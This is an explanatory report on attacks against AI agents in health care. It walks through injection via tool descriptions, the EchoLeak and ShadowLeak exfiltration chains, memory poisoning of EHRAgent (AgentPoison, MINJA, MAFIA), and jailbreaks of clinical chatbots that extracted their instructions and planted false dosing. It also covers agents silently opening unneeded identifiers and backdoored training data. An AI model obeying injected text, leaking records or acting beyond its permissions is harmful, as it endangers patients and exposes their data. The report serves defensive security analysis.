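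Estimates of how many companies are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure appears to be based on the share that use the products (42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog), but a company can use a product without letting an agent change its settings. Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies. All the reported attacks were laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026), and nobody has confirmed one against a company's live systems.

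Callahan (2026) writes in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry blocked one specific attack text within nine days of Tenet's report in June, but declined to make a deeper change, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry's service has to accept error reports from software running in strangers' browsers, so it cannot easily tell a false report from a real one.

Newer models still have this weakness. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on people who use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to check whether outside software is safe. Text that the attacker had spread through the software's source code made the agents run the attacker's code. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in modes where the agent proceeds without asking a person to approve each step.

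### Attacks through tool descriptions

An attacker can also reach an agent through its tools. Before the agent starts work, its software gives the model the developer's description of what each tool does and what arguments it needs. Many agents now get tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anyone who can change a description can add instructions to it, and the model reads them before it opens a log or a patient's record.

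For example, an attacker might alter a laboratory tool's description by adding a false requirement that every patient have an extra set of tests before the agent can submit a diagnosis. The agent could then reach the right diagnosis but still order unnecessary tests. A reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would miss this, and the patient might face extra blood draws, costs and delays.

This attack requires more access than sending a failed web request, because the attacker has to tamper with a tool the hospital already uses or get the hospital to install a malicious one. But once the text is in place, it may work better than text in ordinary data. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of more than 50 services across 14 fields, including medicine. Attacks through tool descriptions and skills (stored instructions for particular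 tasks) succeeded more often than attacks through emails, documents and other data. The team suggests that agents treat text in ordinary data as more external than tool descriptions and skills.

Chen and colleagues used an AI agent to write the attacks. The agent revised each attack for up to ten rounds, stopping once the attack worked on an agent running GPT-5.1. The team then ran the successful attacks unchanged on eight other agent setups. Software checked the state of the simulated service afterwards, such as whether a payment had gone through, so an agent could not pass by merely saying it had refused. The table shows the attacks' success rates when the user's request was innocent and someone else had planted the attack.

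| Agent software and model | All 14 fields | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 62.1% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 49.1% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 19.1% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 48.2% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 65.9% |

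Claude Code had one of the lowest overall attack success rates, yet more than half of the attacks on its medical tasks succeeded, compared with only 7.1% of those on its financial tasks. Chen and colleagues note that agents were often more careful with financial tasks, ignoring even obvious injections in the tool descriptions.

The medical figures combine attacks through data, tool descriptions and skills, so they don't show how much tool descriptions contributed. They also come from attacks that had already worked on one agent, so they are higher than the success rate of a first attempt.

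Some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. Chen and colleagues saw this often with OpenAI's and Google's agent software, and they think it happens because these agents send several tool calls at once without considering the consequences of each. If such an agent placed a clinical order in a hospital, refusing afterward would not cancel the order.

### Orders written to a health record

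Few studies have measured attacks on agents that write to an EHR. Most tests of these agents, such as PhysicianBench and *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), measure competence. The second has 18 tools, three of which make simulated changes to the record. An agent can do well on such tests and still follow a forged instruction in a referral letter. Studies of poisoned letters and notes mostly measured the advice a model gave, so their success rates do not show how often an agent would have placed the order.

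Ghafouri's study of planted errors comes closer because it examined the orders themselves, but it did not involve an attacker. The agents also made many mistakes of their own, and the benchmark's grader accepted only 48% of one model's runs and 45% of the other's. A study of attacks on these agents would therefore have to separate the attacker's effect from a high rate of ordinary failure.

As with the skipped laboratory checks, the agent's final answer stayed the same when Ghafouri multiplied or divided 18 drug doses by ten. When the six judging models could see the full run, only MedGemma missed potentially dangerous overdoses, even though it was the one judge with extra medical training.

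Together, the judges and a rule-based checker that could read the whole record caught 97% of the planted errors. The checker's rules cover the patient's identity, the dose and the required laboratory tests, which are among the things Ghafouri had altered. But those rules might miss an attacker's request for a needless test on the right patient with a valid code.

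## Patient data exposed by assistants with access to records

An assistant that can only read health records cannot place a harmful order, but it can still expose patients' data. There are three ways this can happen:

- The model reads data it does not need. A doctor asks whether a patient's kidney function is getting worse, and the assistant also opens the patient's address and social security number.
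- The model shows data to the wrong person. A receptionist asks about tomorrow's appointments and gets a summary that mentions a psychiatric diagnosis.
- The model sends data out of the organisation, for example in a message or in a web address that its software loads.

A hospital has to check a different place for each kind of exposure. The log of tool calls shows what data the model read, and the model's answer shows what data the user received. Data sent out through a web address may appear only in network traffic.

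Reading unneeded records is a risk even when the assistant has permission, because any data in the model's input can end up in a later answer or message. In January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant, was summarising emails marked confidential. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces this to a coding error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The UK's National Health Service flagged the problem internally, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). Copilot should not have read the emails, but they were in users' own folders, so it did not necessarily show them to anyone new.

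### How an assistant gets around access rules

An EHR limits which records each user can see. A billing clerk, for example, might be able to see insurance details but not therapy notes. Suppose the hospital adds an assistant that connects through its own account, which can read every record. The clerk asks it to summarise a patient's year, and the assistant requests the therapy notes. The EHR returns them because it checks the assistant's permissions, not the clerk's. The clerk then reads a summary of notes they could not have opened directly.

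This is another example of the confused deputy problem. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and highlights a rule for limiting what they can access. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's.

Connecting the assistant through the clerk's own account would solve the clerk's case, but it would not stop an outsider whose text the assistant reads while working for someone with more access. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, give an example in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in the email tells her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose the day of the month that matches it. The revenue is $7 million, so the draft reply suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it. A filter that searches the draft for confidential figures would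 probably miss the leak too, because the draft contains only a date.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose that software check the permissions of everyone who will receive a model's output before the model sees a document. For example, if Alice may see revenue figures but Bob may not, an assistant writing for both could use only documents that both may read, unless Alice agreed to an exception. In a clinic, a draft reply to a patient could draw only on records that the patient may see.

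### Identifiers opened without need

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measured how often medical agents open identifiers they do not need. The study ran 374,000 trials on five models, using synthetic records for 100 patients. Each agent had one tool for clinical information, one for laboratory results and one for identifiers such as names, addresses and social security numbers. The identifiers were marker strings that software could search for in the final answer.

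Four of the nine tasks, such as looking up a record number, required identifiers, while the other five, such as checking for drug interactions, did not. In each trial, the model chose which tools to call and then wrote an answer from the results. If it called the identifier tool unnecessarily and no marker appeared in the answer, the team counted it as a silent access.

The agent's standing instructions set one of four levels of restriction:

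1. Gather all available information with every tool. This was the worst case.
2. No instruction about privacy.
3. Open identifiers only when strictly necessary.
4. Follow a full institutional policy, modelled on the US rule that staff should use the minimum necessary data.

At every level, the identifier tool's own description also said that it was restricted.

The user's request came in seven versions, one of them plain. In each of the other six, the user claimed to be a senior auditor, demanded a particular data format, claimed an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, told it to retrieve the full record first, or claimed that all tool calls had prior approval.

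The table covers the tasks that did not require identifiers. The first two columns of figures combine levels 2 to 4.

| Model | Opened identifiers | Opened them silently | Opened them silently under the full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

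GPT-5.5 opened identifiers in 20.9% of trials when its instructions told it to gather everything, in 0.5% when they did not mention privacy, and never at the two stricter levels. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, although its abstract says the model never opened identifiers. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers without need, but at level 3 it also skipped 15.4% of the lookups that the other tasks required. The table is not a strict ranking, because the team ran these two models only once, with one set of wordings, and the models' reasoning settings differed.

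Under the full policy, 48% to 93% of the unneeded accesses by the other three models left no marker in the answer. A good answer about kidney function would not include a social security number, so the number's absence does not show whether the model accessed it. The search for markers could miss a paraphrased identifier, so the true percentages may be somewhat lower.

Claiming prior approval had the largest effect. Across levels 2 to 4, it led these three models to open identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for the plain request. The example wording also included an instruction to call every tool, so the claim of approval may not explain the whole effect. Under the full policy, the claim produced silent access in 38.2% of trials with Qwen and 12.0% with DeepSeek, but none with GPT-OSS. The instruction to ignore privacy constraints was more effective on GPT-OSS,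 producing silent access in 7.6% of trials.

The agent's answers were not clearly better when it opened the identifiers. GPT-5.4 graded a sample of the answers for clinical quality on a four-point scale, and the average scores were similar either way.

The team then tested three ways of checking each tool call before it ran. Under the full policy, DeepSeek had proposed 1,356 unneeded calls to the identifier tool and 3,832 necessary ones. When DeepSeek judged its own calls, it let through 12 of the unneeded ones and blocked 48 of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 let through no unneeded calls and blocked 22 necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but it used the study's own labels for which tasks required identifiers. Each check reduced silent access from 3.7% of trials to almost zero.

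The two checker models also received the criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks, so these are best-case results. A hospital's requests are harder to sort, and its free-text notes often mix names with clinical details.

The study tested only requests from users, not instructions injected into a record. A forged approval in a referral letter might work better or worse than one from the user. The checker models also read the agent's reasoning before each call, so injected text that influenced this reasoning might mislead them too.

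Data can also spread where users don't see it when several agents share a task. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to another agent. They tested older models, including GPT-4o, on tasks in health care and three other fields, and measured unnecessary exposure of data rather than theft. Sensitive data that the task did not require appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of multi-agent runs. The figure rose to 68.9% when they also counted messages between agents and shared memory. In 41.7% of runs, therefore, the data spread only inside the system, where a check of final answers would not find it.

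### EchoLeak: data sent out without a click

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that they could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the flaw, which has the official identifier CVE-2025-32711. Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. Outsiders could not put questions to it, but they could send email that it would later read. The attack had five steps:

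1. The attacker sends a long email covering many common office topics, which makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it. The instructions address the human recipient and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection filter does not catch them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of these topics, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot puts the most sensitive information in its input into the web address of an image. It also leaves the email out of its list of sources.
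4. Copilot's software normally removes outside links from answers, but it misses this one because the link uses a less common format.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service fetches pages from other sites on request. The service passes the address, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server.

The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to click anything. The attack could take whatever was in the model's input at the time, such as the conversation and retrieved documents, but not the whole mailbox at once.

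Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Microsoft also began removing such links and images from incoming outside messages. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These changes block the route the researchers used but may not stop every injection. In October 2025, another Copilot flaw that could disclose information received the same 9.3 rating, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025).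 The flaw is recorded only as command injection, so it may have worked differently.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive data, add it to a web address, and visit that address. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's employer might not have seen it on its own network. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025.

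### What carries over to a health record

An attack like EchoLeak needs outside text that the model will read, private data in the same input and a way to send that data out. Health records provide the first two, since patients' messages and referral letters are stored alongside confidential notes.

How patient data can leak out depends on the software. EchoLeak relied on specific gaps in Microsoft's link filter and list of approved sites, and an EHR that never loads outside images would not have this weakness. But data can leave an EHR by other routes, such as the patient messages that agents in *PhysicianBench* can send. A reply to a portal message goes directly to its sender, who may be the attacker.

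How much an attacker could learn depends on what the assistant can retrieve. A malicious patient would mostly get their own data if the assistant can open only their chart, but the same message could expose other patients' data if it can search all records. Copilot searched widely because office workers need answers from many files, whereas a tool that drafts replies to patients rarely needs more than one chart.

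Amanna and Shinde of Google Cloud wrote in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) that nobody had yet publicly tied a large health care data breach to an attack specific to generative AI, which they attribute to how new the systems are. They add that it would be very hard to prove from traditional logs that injected text had manipulated a model, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Hospitals that use AI office assistants face a more direct risk, because staff emails and documents can also contain patient data.

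### Controlling what the model writes

Some developers let the model read restricted data and try to control what it reveals. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on medical-system documents with four staff roles, such as clinicians and accountants, and four permission levels each.

A language model represents its input internally as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Sun and colleagues found that adding a permission rule to the prompt shifts these numbers in consistent directions. In one model, 13 directions out of a possible 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions, R, and uses them to adjust each hidden state h while the model writes:

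z = Rh

h′ = h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z)

Here z is the part of the hidden state that lies along the learned directions. The offset version of PERMIT replaces z with Wz + b, where W and b are learned separately for each permission level, and α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the hidden state and the model's original weights stay the same. A gated version instead multiplies each number in z by a value between 0 and 1, which weakens some directions more than others.

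The table shows the leakage rate, the share of answers that revealed information the user was not permitted to see. In the last column, the prompt also told the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rule | 96.8% | 97.0% | not reported |
| Rule in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 14.0% |
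| ControlNet, an earlier method | 1.0% | 17.7% | 7.8% |
| PERMIT, offset | 0.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| PERMIT, gated | 0.1% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

PERMIT also withheld less of what users were allowed to see than ControlNet did. On a 0-to-1 scale for complete and correct answers, its offset version scored 0.83 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, while ControlNet scored 0.62 on both.

A leakage rate of 1% is still high if an attacker can keep asking. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one leak. Sun and colleagues did not test PERMIT against an attacker who adapts to the defence. They offer no formal guarantee and say that it should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and other software must supply the user's correct permission level.

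### Permissions enforced in the database

Whether a model discloses patient data can depend on who the prompt says will receive it. In an example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model refused a user's request for everything it had on a patient and revealed none of the nine protected fields. When the prompt said that the answer would go to an AI agent, the model revealed all nine, although the request and the privacy policy were the same.

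A database, by contrast, compares the user's role with the requested data and applies the same rule however the request is worded. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) distinguishes these fixed checks from the free-form output of language models. If the billing clerk's assistant writes a query and the database runs it with the clerk's permissions, injected text may cause the model to request the therapy notes. The database will reject that query, so the model will not receive the notes and cannot reveal them.

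Software can also stop the model from writing a forbidden query. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) blocks forbidden columns while the model generates the query, and reports 0% leakage with three open models. This works because a query has to name the columns it uses. Blocking a diagnosis in ordinary prose would be much harder, because prose can describe the same illness in many ways.

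Database permissions also have gaps. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that someone who cannot see a salary may still work it out from the hourly wage and hours worked. Similarly, someone who cannot see an HIV diagnosis might infer it from a medication list. Permissions do not check whether an authorised user currently needs a particular record, so they would not prevent the unneeded access that Lee, Banerjee and Lee measured. They would not have stopped EchoLeak either, because Copilot used only files that the employee was allowed to read.

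Once a hospital trains a model on patient records, the database's access controls also can't prevent the model from revealing them. The model may repeat or paraphrase what it learned without querying the database, so no permission check takes place. Bhatt and colleagues therefore argue that only people allowed to read every document used to train such a model should have access to it.

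## False entries in agent memory and saved clinical notes

A false referral letter misleads a model only while the letter is in its input, unless software saves what the model wrote after reading it. Some agents consult records of past tasks when a similar task comes up, and clinical software saves notes that other models and doctors read later. By then the attacker may be gone, and the later reader may never see the original text.

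*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes the process with two equations. When session t ends, the system updates its memory M:

M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

Here τ(t) is the full record of the session, including whatever the agent's tools returned, and U stands for the system's way of saving it, such as extracting facts or merging entries. Before each session, the system retrieves material c(t) that bears on the user's request x(t):

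c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

An attacker who controls one tool result in one session puts false text into the record of that session. If the agent saves that text to memory, it can retrieve it in any later session, even when the later request and tool results are all genuine.

### How EHRAgent finds similar cases

Researchers have tested several of these attacks on EHRAgent, a research agent that answers questions about patients by writing code and running it on a hospital database. Each record in its memory holds a past question, the agent's reasoning and the code it wrote. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records, usually four, and uses them as worked examples.

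To compare questions, an embedding model turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, which cosine similarity measures:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a doctor asks what patient A was prescribed this week. With invented figures, the ranking might look like this:

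| Rank | Stored question | Similarity | Patient whose data the stored code reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What was patient A prescribed last week? | 0.96 | B (false) |
| 2 | What was patient A prescribed in May? | 0.94 | A |
| 3 | What was patient C prescribed this week? | 0.93 | C |
| 4 | Which drugs did patient A stop taking? | 0.88 | B (false) |
| 5 | How long did patient A stay in intensive care? | 0.71 | A |

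The agent receives the first four records. In two of the three about patient A, the stored work reads patient B's data, so the agent may do the same. The ranking compares only the questions, not whether the stored work is correct. Genuine records can still push false ones out of the first four. If a colleague had already asked another question about patient A's prescriptions, with a similarity of 0.95, the false record in fourth place would drop to fifth and the agent would not see it.

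### AgentPoison: writing to the memory directly

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker can add records to the memory. They gave EHRAgent 700 genuine records and two false ones, which contained a short trigger phrase and showed the agent deleting a patient's data. They worded the phrase so that the memory search would place any question containing it close to the false records and far from ordinary questions. The agent behaved normally when a question didn't contain the phrase.

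With GPT-3.5 as the agent's model, questions containing the trigger retrieved only false records in 98% to 99% of tests, and the agent issued the deletion command in 54% to 58%. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80% for the three kinds of agent in the study, but the detailed results show that this is how often retrieval succeeded, and that the harmful outcome followed in 62.6% of tests.

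Having a model rephrase each question before retrieval was a simple defence that worked fairly well on EHRAgent. It cut deletions to 17%, probably because the new wording broke up the trigger, but it did little for the study's driving and question-answering agents.

The attack is also demanding, because the attacker has to write to the memory and then get the trigger phrase into a doctor's question. Chen, Xiang and colleagues point out that some agents rely on outside retrieval services or on public sources such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. This makes a better case that attacks on a shared reference library are plausible than that attacks on a hospital agent's private history are.

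### MINJA: ordinary questions only

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions. The agent itself writes the false records to its memory.

The attacker asks about one patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under another patient's number. The agent does so and saves the exchange. The attacker then shortens the explanation over several more questions. The agent keeps looking up the wrong patient because it is now copying its own earlier records, and the last saved questions look like ordinary ones. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, these records rank high in the agent's memory search.

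EHRAgent is an easy target because it saves every exchange. A shopping agent in the same study saved only successful purchases, because a shopper can see whether the right item arrived. A doctor who asks for a figure from a database usually has no similar way to check that the answer is right.

Dong and colleagues ran the attack with GPT-4 on MIMIC-III and eICU, two research databases of de-identified hospital records. For each database they chose nine pairs of a target and its false replacement. They mixed 15 attack questions per pair with 50 ordinary ones, then asked 30 new questions about the target.

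| | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack swapped | One patient for another | One drug for another |
| Attack questions that produced a false record | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| Later questions answered with the false reasoning | 57.0% | 90.0% |
| Lowest and highest rate among the nine pairs | 43.3% to 76.7% | 86.7% to 96.7% |

Accuracy on questions about other patients and drugs hardly changed on average, so staff would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

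The attack depends on a memory that all users share. Sharing memory is useful because one nurse's question can help the agent answer another's. But EHRAgent is a tool for clinicians, so someone attacking a hospital would have to be an employee or have a stolen login, and far fewer people meet that condition than can send a clinic a message.

### Do genuine records crowd out the false ones?

A hospital agent's memory would quickly fill with genuine records, which can make MINJA less effective than it is against a new, nearly empty memory. Dong and colleagues found that on three of the MIMIC-III pairs, raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. On eICU, it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and alike, so genuine records are more likely to be retrieved instead of the false ones.

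*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper drop in attack success. When the agent's memory started empty, MINJA succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% against Llama 3.1 8B. Starting with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, cut these rates to 6.67% and 0%. The team expects the attack to be very hard to carry out in a real system with millions of records. But the test used only one pair of patients and one final question, and success rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three.

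In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a larger scale, using GPT-5.4 mini and filling EHRAgent's memory with 5,842 genuine records. They then added a screening model that rejected questions that looked like injections.

| MINJA's success rate | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 57.0% | 90.0% |
| With 5,842 genuine records | 60.1% | 66.3% |
| With the same records and screening | 8.4% | 0% |

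The first two rows are not directly comparable, because the repeat used a newer model and more attack questions (90 per pair on MIMIC-III and 30 on eICU). Even so, thousands of genuine records did not stop the attack, although six had nearly stopped it in Sunil's test.

This may be because Chen, Gao and colleagues removed every genuine record about the targeted patients before they began, whereas Sunil's six records included two about the target. How often staff have asked about a patient may matter more than the size of the memory. If so, new patients are the most exposed, because the memory holds nothing genuine about them.

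The other difference is that Sunil and colleagues ranked records by how many characters differ between two questions, which penalises any added text. When Chen, Gao and colleagues tried character-based ranking, at least one of MINJA's records reached the top four for only 3.8% of questions, compared with 75.1% with their usual embedding model.

### Screening questions and stored records

Screening did far more than crowding to stop MINJA, but its effect varied between patient pairs. With screening, the attack succeeded on an average of 8.4% of questions. The rate was below 2% for seven of the nine pairs, but 41% and 30% for the other two.

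Screening results also depend on the instructions the screening model is given. In the original study, a model told to look for claims that one patient's data is stored under another patient caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III. A model told to flag anything risky caught 123, but also flagged 34 of 50 ordinary questions. Dong and colleagues don't think the specific instruction is worth pursuing because it caught no attacks on their other agents. A hospital that runs one agent on one database might still reasonably use it.

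Such claims are hard to screen out because they are sometimes true. Hospitals do merge duplicate patient records. When Chen, Gao and colleagues told a model exactly what kind of false claim to look for, it also flagged all 24 of the legitimate merge records in their test. The wording alone doesn't show whether a merge is real, but checking the hospital's own register of patients could.

The same team then built a stronger attack, MAFIA, which also uses only ordinary questions. It succeeded on most test questions in both databases despite the genuine records and the screening. In one of their examples, a clinician makes an ordinary request for a patient's prescriptions. The agent repeats the false claim in its reasoning as a fact about the database, writes code that looks up the wrong patient number, and returns another patient's prescriptions. The clinician might then treat the first patient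 based on the wrong drug list, and the second patient's data has gone to someone who did not ask for it. Database permissions would block the query only if the clinician had no right to see the second patient's records.

Defences that check the memory itself have performed poorly so far. A-MemGuard, which compares retrieved records with one another, flagged 68% of MINJA's false records when they were retrieved, but also 43% of the genuine ones. Sunil and colleagues had a model give each new record a trust score before saving it. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 records it scored, which left the agent with no memory to use. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 records, all with the maximum score of 1.0, and 54 of them were malicious. Filtering by trust score later could not remove the malicious records because they scored as high as the genuine ones.

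Cleaning up after an attack could also be difficult. Chen, Gao and colleagues stopped the agent from saving new records while they measured the attack's success. In normal use, EHRAgent would save each wrong answer as another example, so deleting the attacker's records might leave those answers behind.

### Private and selective memories

Giving each user a separate memory would stop MINJA unless the attacker took over the victim's account, but not false text that reaches the agent through a document or a tool, as in MemoryDojo's equations. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, found that false memories from tools or other agents changed answers more often than those from users. Without a defence, false memories pushed the agents towards the attacker's chosen answer in 55% to 67% of cases. Filtering the memory cut the overall rate to about 27%.

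Many newer systems extract facts from exchanges and rewrite them instead of saving the whole exchange. This can separate a trigger from the false claim it is supposed to activate. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a different paper with the same short title, tested three of these selective systems on a medical question-answering agent. AgentPoison succeeded 51% of the time with plain storage but 0% to 8% with the selective systems. MINJA succeeded 3% to 11% of the time with the selective systems, but it had reached only 6% with plain storage, so little of its failure can be attributed to selective memory. The paper's own attack succeeded in most tests on all three systems.

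Developers also have a reason not to restrict what agents save and retrieve. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. The rise in Sunil's test when the agent retrieved ten records is a small example of this.

### Saved notes in commercial products

Even without agent memory, a clinical product can carry a false statement forward by saving it in a note. In early 2026 the security company Mindgard tested two products, and in one of them a false statement remained after the conversation that produced it had ended.

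Heidi Health makes a scribe, software that drafts notes from a consultation. New Zealand has deployed it in emergency departments nationwide, giving more than 1,250 clinicians access. The scribe's standing instructions forbid it to suggest a diagnosis. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* describes how testers got the scribe to reveal these instructions, write a permissive version and then follow it. The scribe had refused to diagnose an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman with fatigue and what felt like indigestion, but complied under the new instructions. It also explained in detail how a doctor could steal a patient's identity.

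The testers typed these requests themselves, as a clinician would, so the test shows a user getting around the rules rather than an outsider deceiving a user. Mindgard doesn't report that the new rules lasted beyond the session or entered a patient's record. A clinician could still paste the resulting diagnosis into a chart.

Heidi first told Mindgard that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports, but its security team asked for the details the same day. Heidi later said that new guardrails blocked the attack, and it gave Mindgard a test system to check. On 1 March, Mindgard confirmed that the problems it had reported were fixed.

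Doctronic's chatbot talks directly to patients. In Utah, it renews routine prescriptions on its own under a state pilot, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026). Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how testers extracted about 60 pages of the chatbot's instructions and then added false updates from invented health authorities. The chatbot accepted that regulators had withdrawn approval for COVID-19 vaccines, that methamphetamine was an unrestricted treatment, and that the standard starting dose of the opioid OxyContin was three times the usual one.

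These changes ended with the session. The testers had not altered the model or its stored knowledge, so a new chat began with the original instructions. The changes mainly endangered the person typing, or someone in the same household who continued the conversation without knowing about them.

The SOAP note lasted longer. This is a standard summary of the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. Doctronic writes one when a patient asks to see a doctor and sends it to the doctor before the video visit. A tester posing as a patient with back pain asked only for the standard opioid dose, but the note recommended triple that dose. A doctor might be suspicious of a patient who demands a high dose of an opioid, but here the dose appeared as the software's recommendation and the patient's request looked normal.

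Doctronic also saved the note and added it as medical history to the chatbot's instructions in later chats. The false dose reappeared in a new conversation without another attack, even though the false update that had produced it was gone.

Mindgard used its own test accounts and did not request a prescription, so the test does not show whether a doctor would have approved the dose. Pavelle, speaking for Doctronic in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), said a licensed physician reviews prescriptions nationwide before authorising them. In Utah, the system applies eligibility rules and protocol checks. Doctronic's programs exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, regardless of what a conversation or note contains.

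That is a good answer for OxyContin, because a fixed exclusion applies even when the model is working from false information. It is weaker for other drugs, because outside Utah the safeguard is a doctor who has just read the note. Mindgard found that doctors could be available within 10 to 15 minutes of a booking, which leaves them little time to question a tidy summary.

The two companies also handled the reports differently. Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January, and an employee replied that the company had passed them to an internal team. Automated messages then closed the support request twice, the second time after Mindgard had written that the problem remained. Mindgard published its findings on 3 March and did not report a fix. Making the chatbot reject false updates would not, by itself, correct the notes it had already saved.

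## Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants false examples in a model's training data. Training on them changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A hospital can delete a false record from an agent's memory, but if a developer has already trained a model on that record, deleting it does not reverse the change to the weights.

### How poisoned examples change a model

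Unlike an evasion attack, poisoning changes the model's parameters θ. Training repeats one small step:

θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ, x, y)

Here L is again the loss on an example x with label y, and η is the step size. Each step makes the model slightly more likely to give x the label y. The calculation is the same whether the label is right or wrong, so anyone who can supply examples can train the model to make errors.

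An attacker may have one of three aims:

- **General loss of accuracy.** Wrong labels on many kinds of scan make a classifier worse at everything. A test on correctly labelled scans will usually reveal the damage.
- **A targeted false belief.** The model learns, for example, that a certain vaccine is dangerous, and stays accurate on other subjects. A test reveals this only if it asks about that vaccine.
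- **A backdoor.** The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase or a particular date. A test reveals this only if it happens to include the trigger.

| Where the poison enters | Who could put it there | What it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone whose pages a developer collects | False beliefs and backdoors |
| Hospital records | Staff, and patients through what they report | False beliefs about one group of patients |
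| Labels | People who mark scans or rate a model's answers | Any of the three aims |
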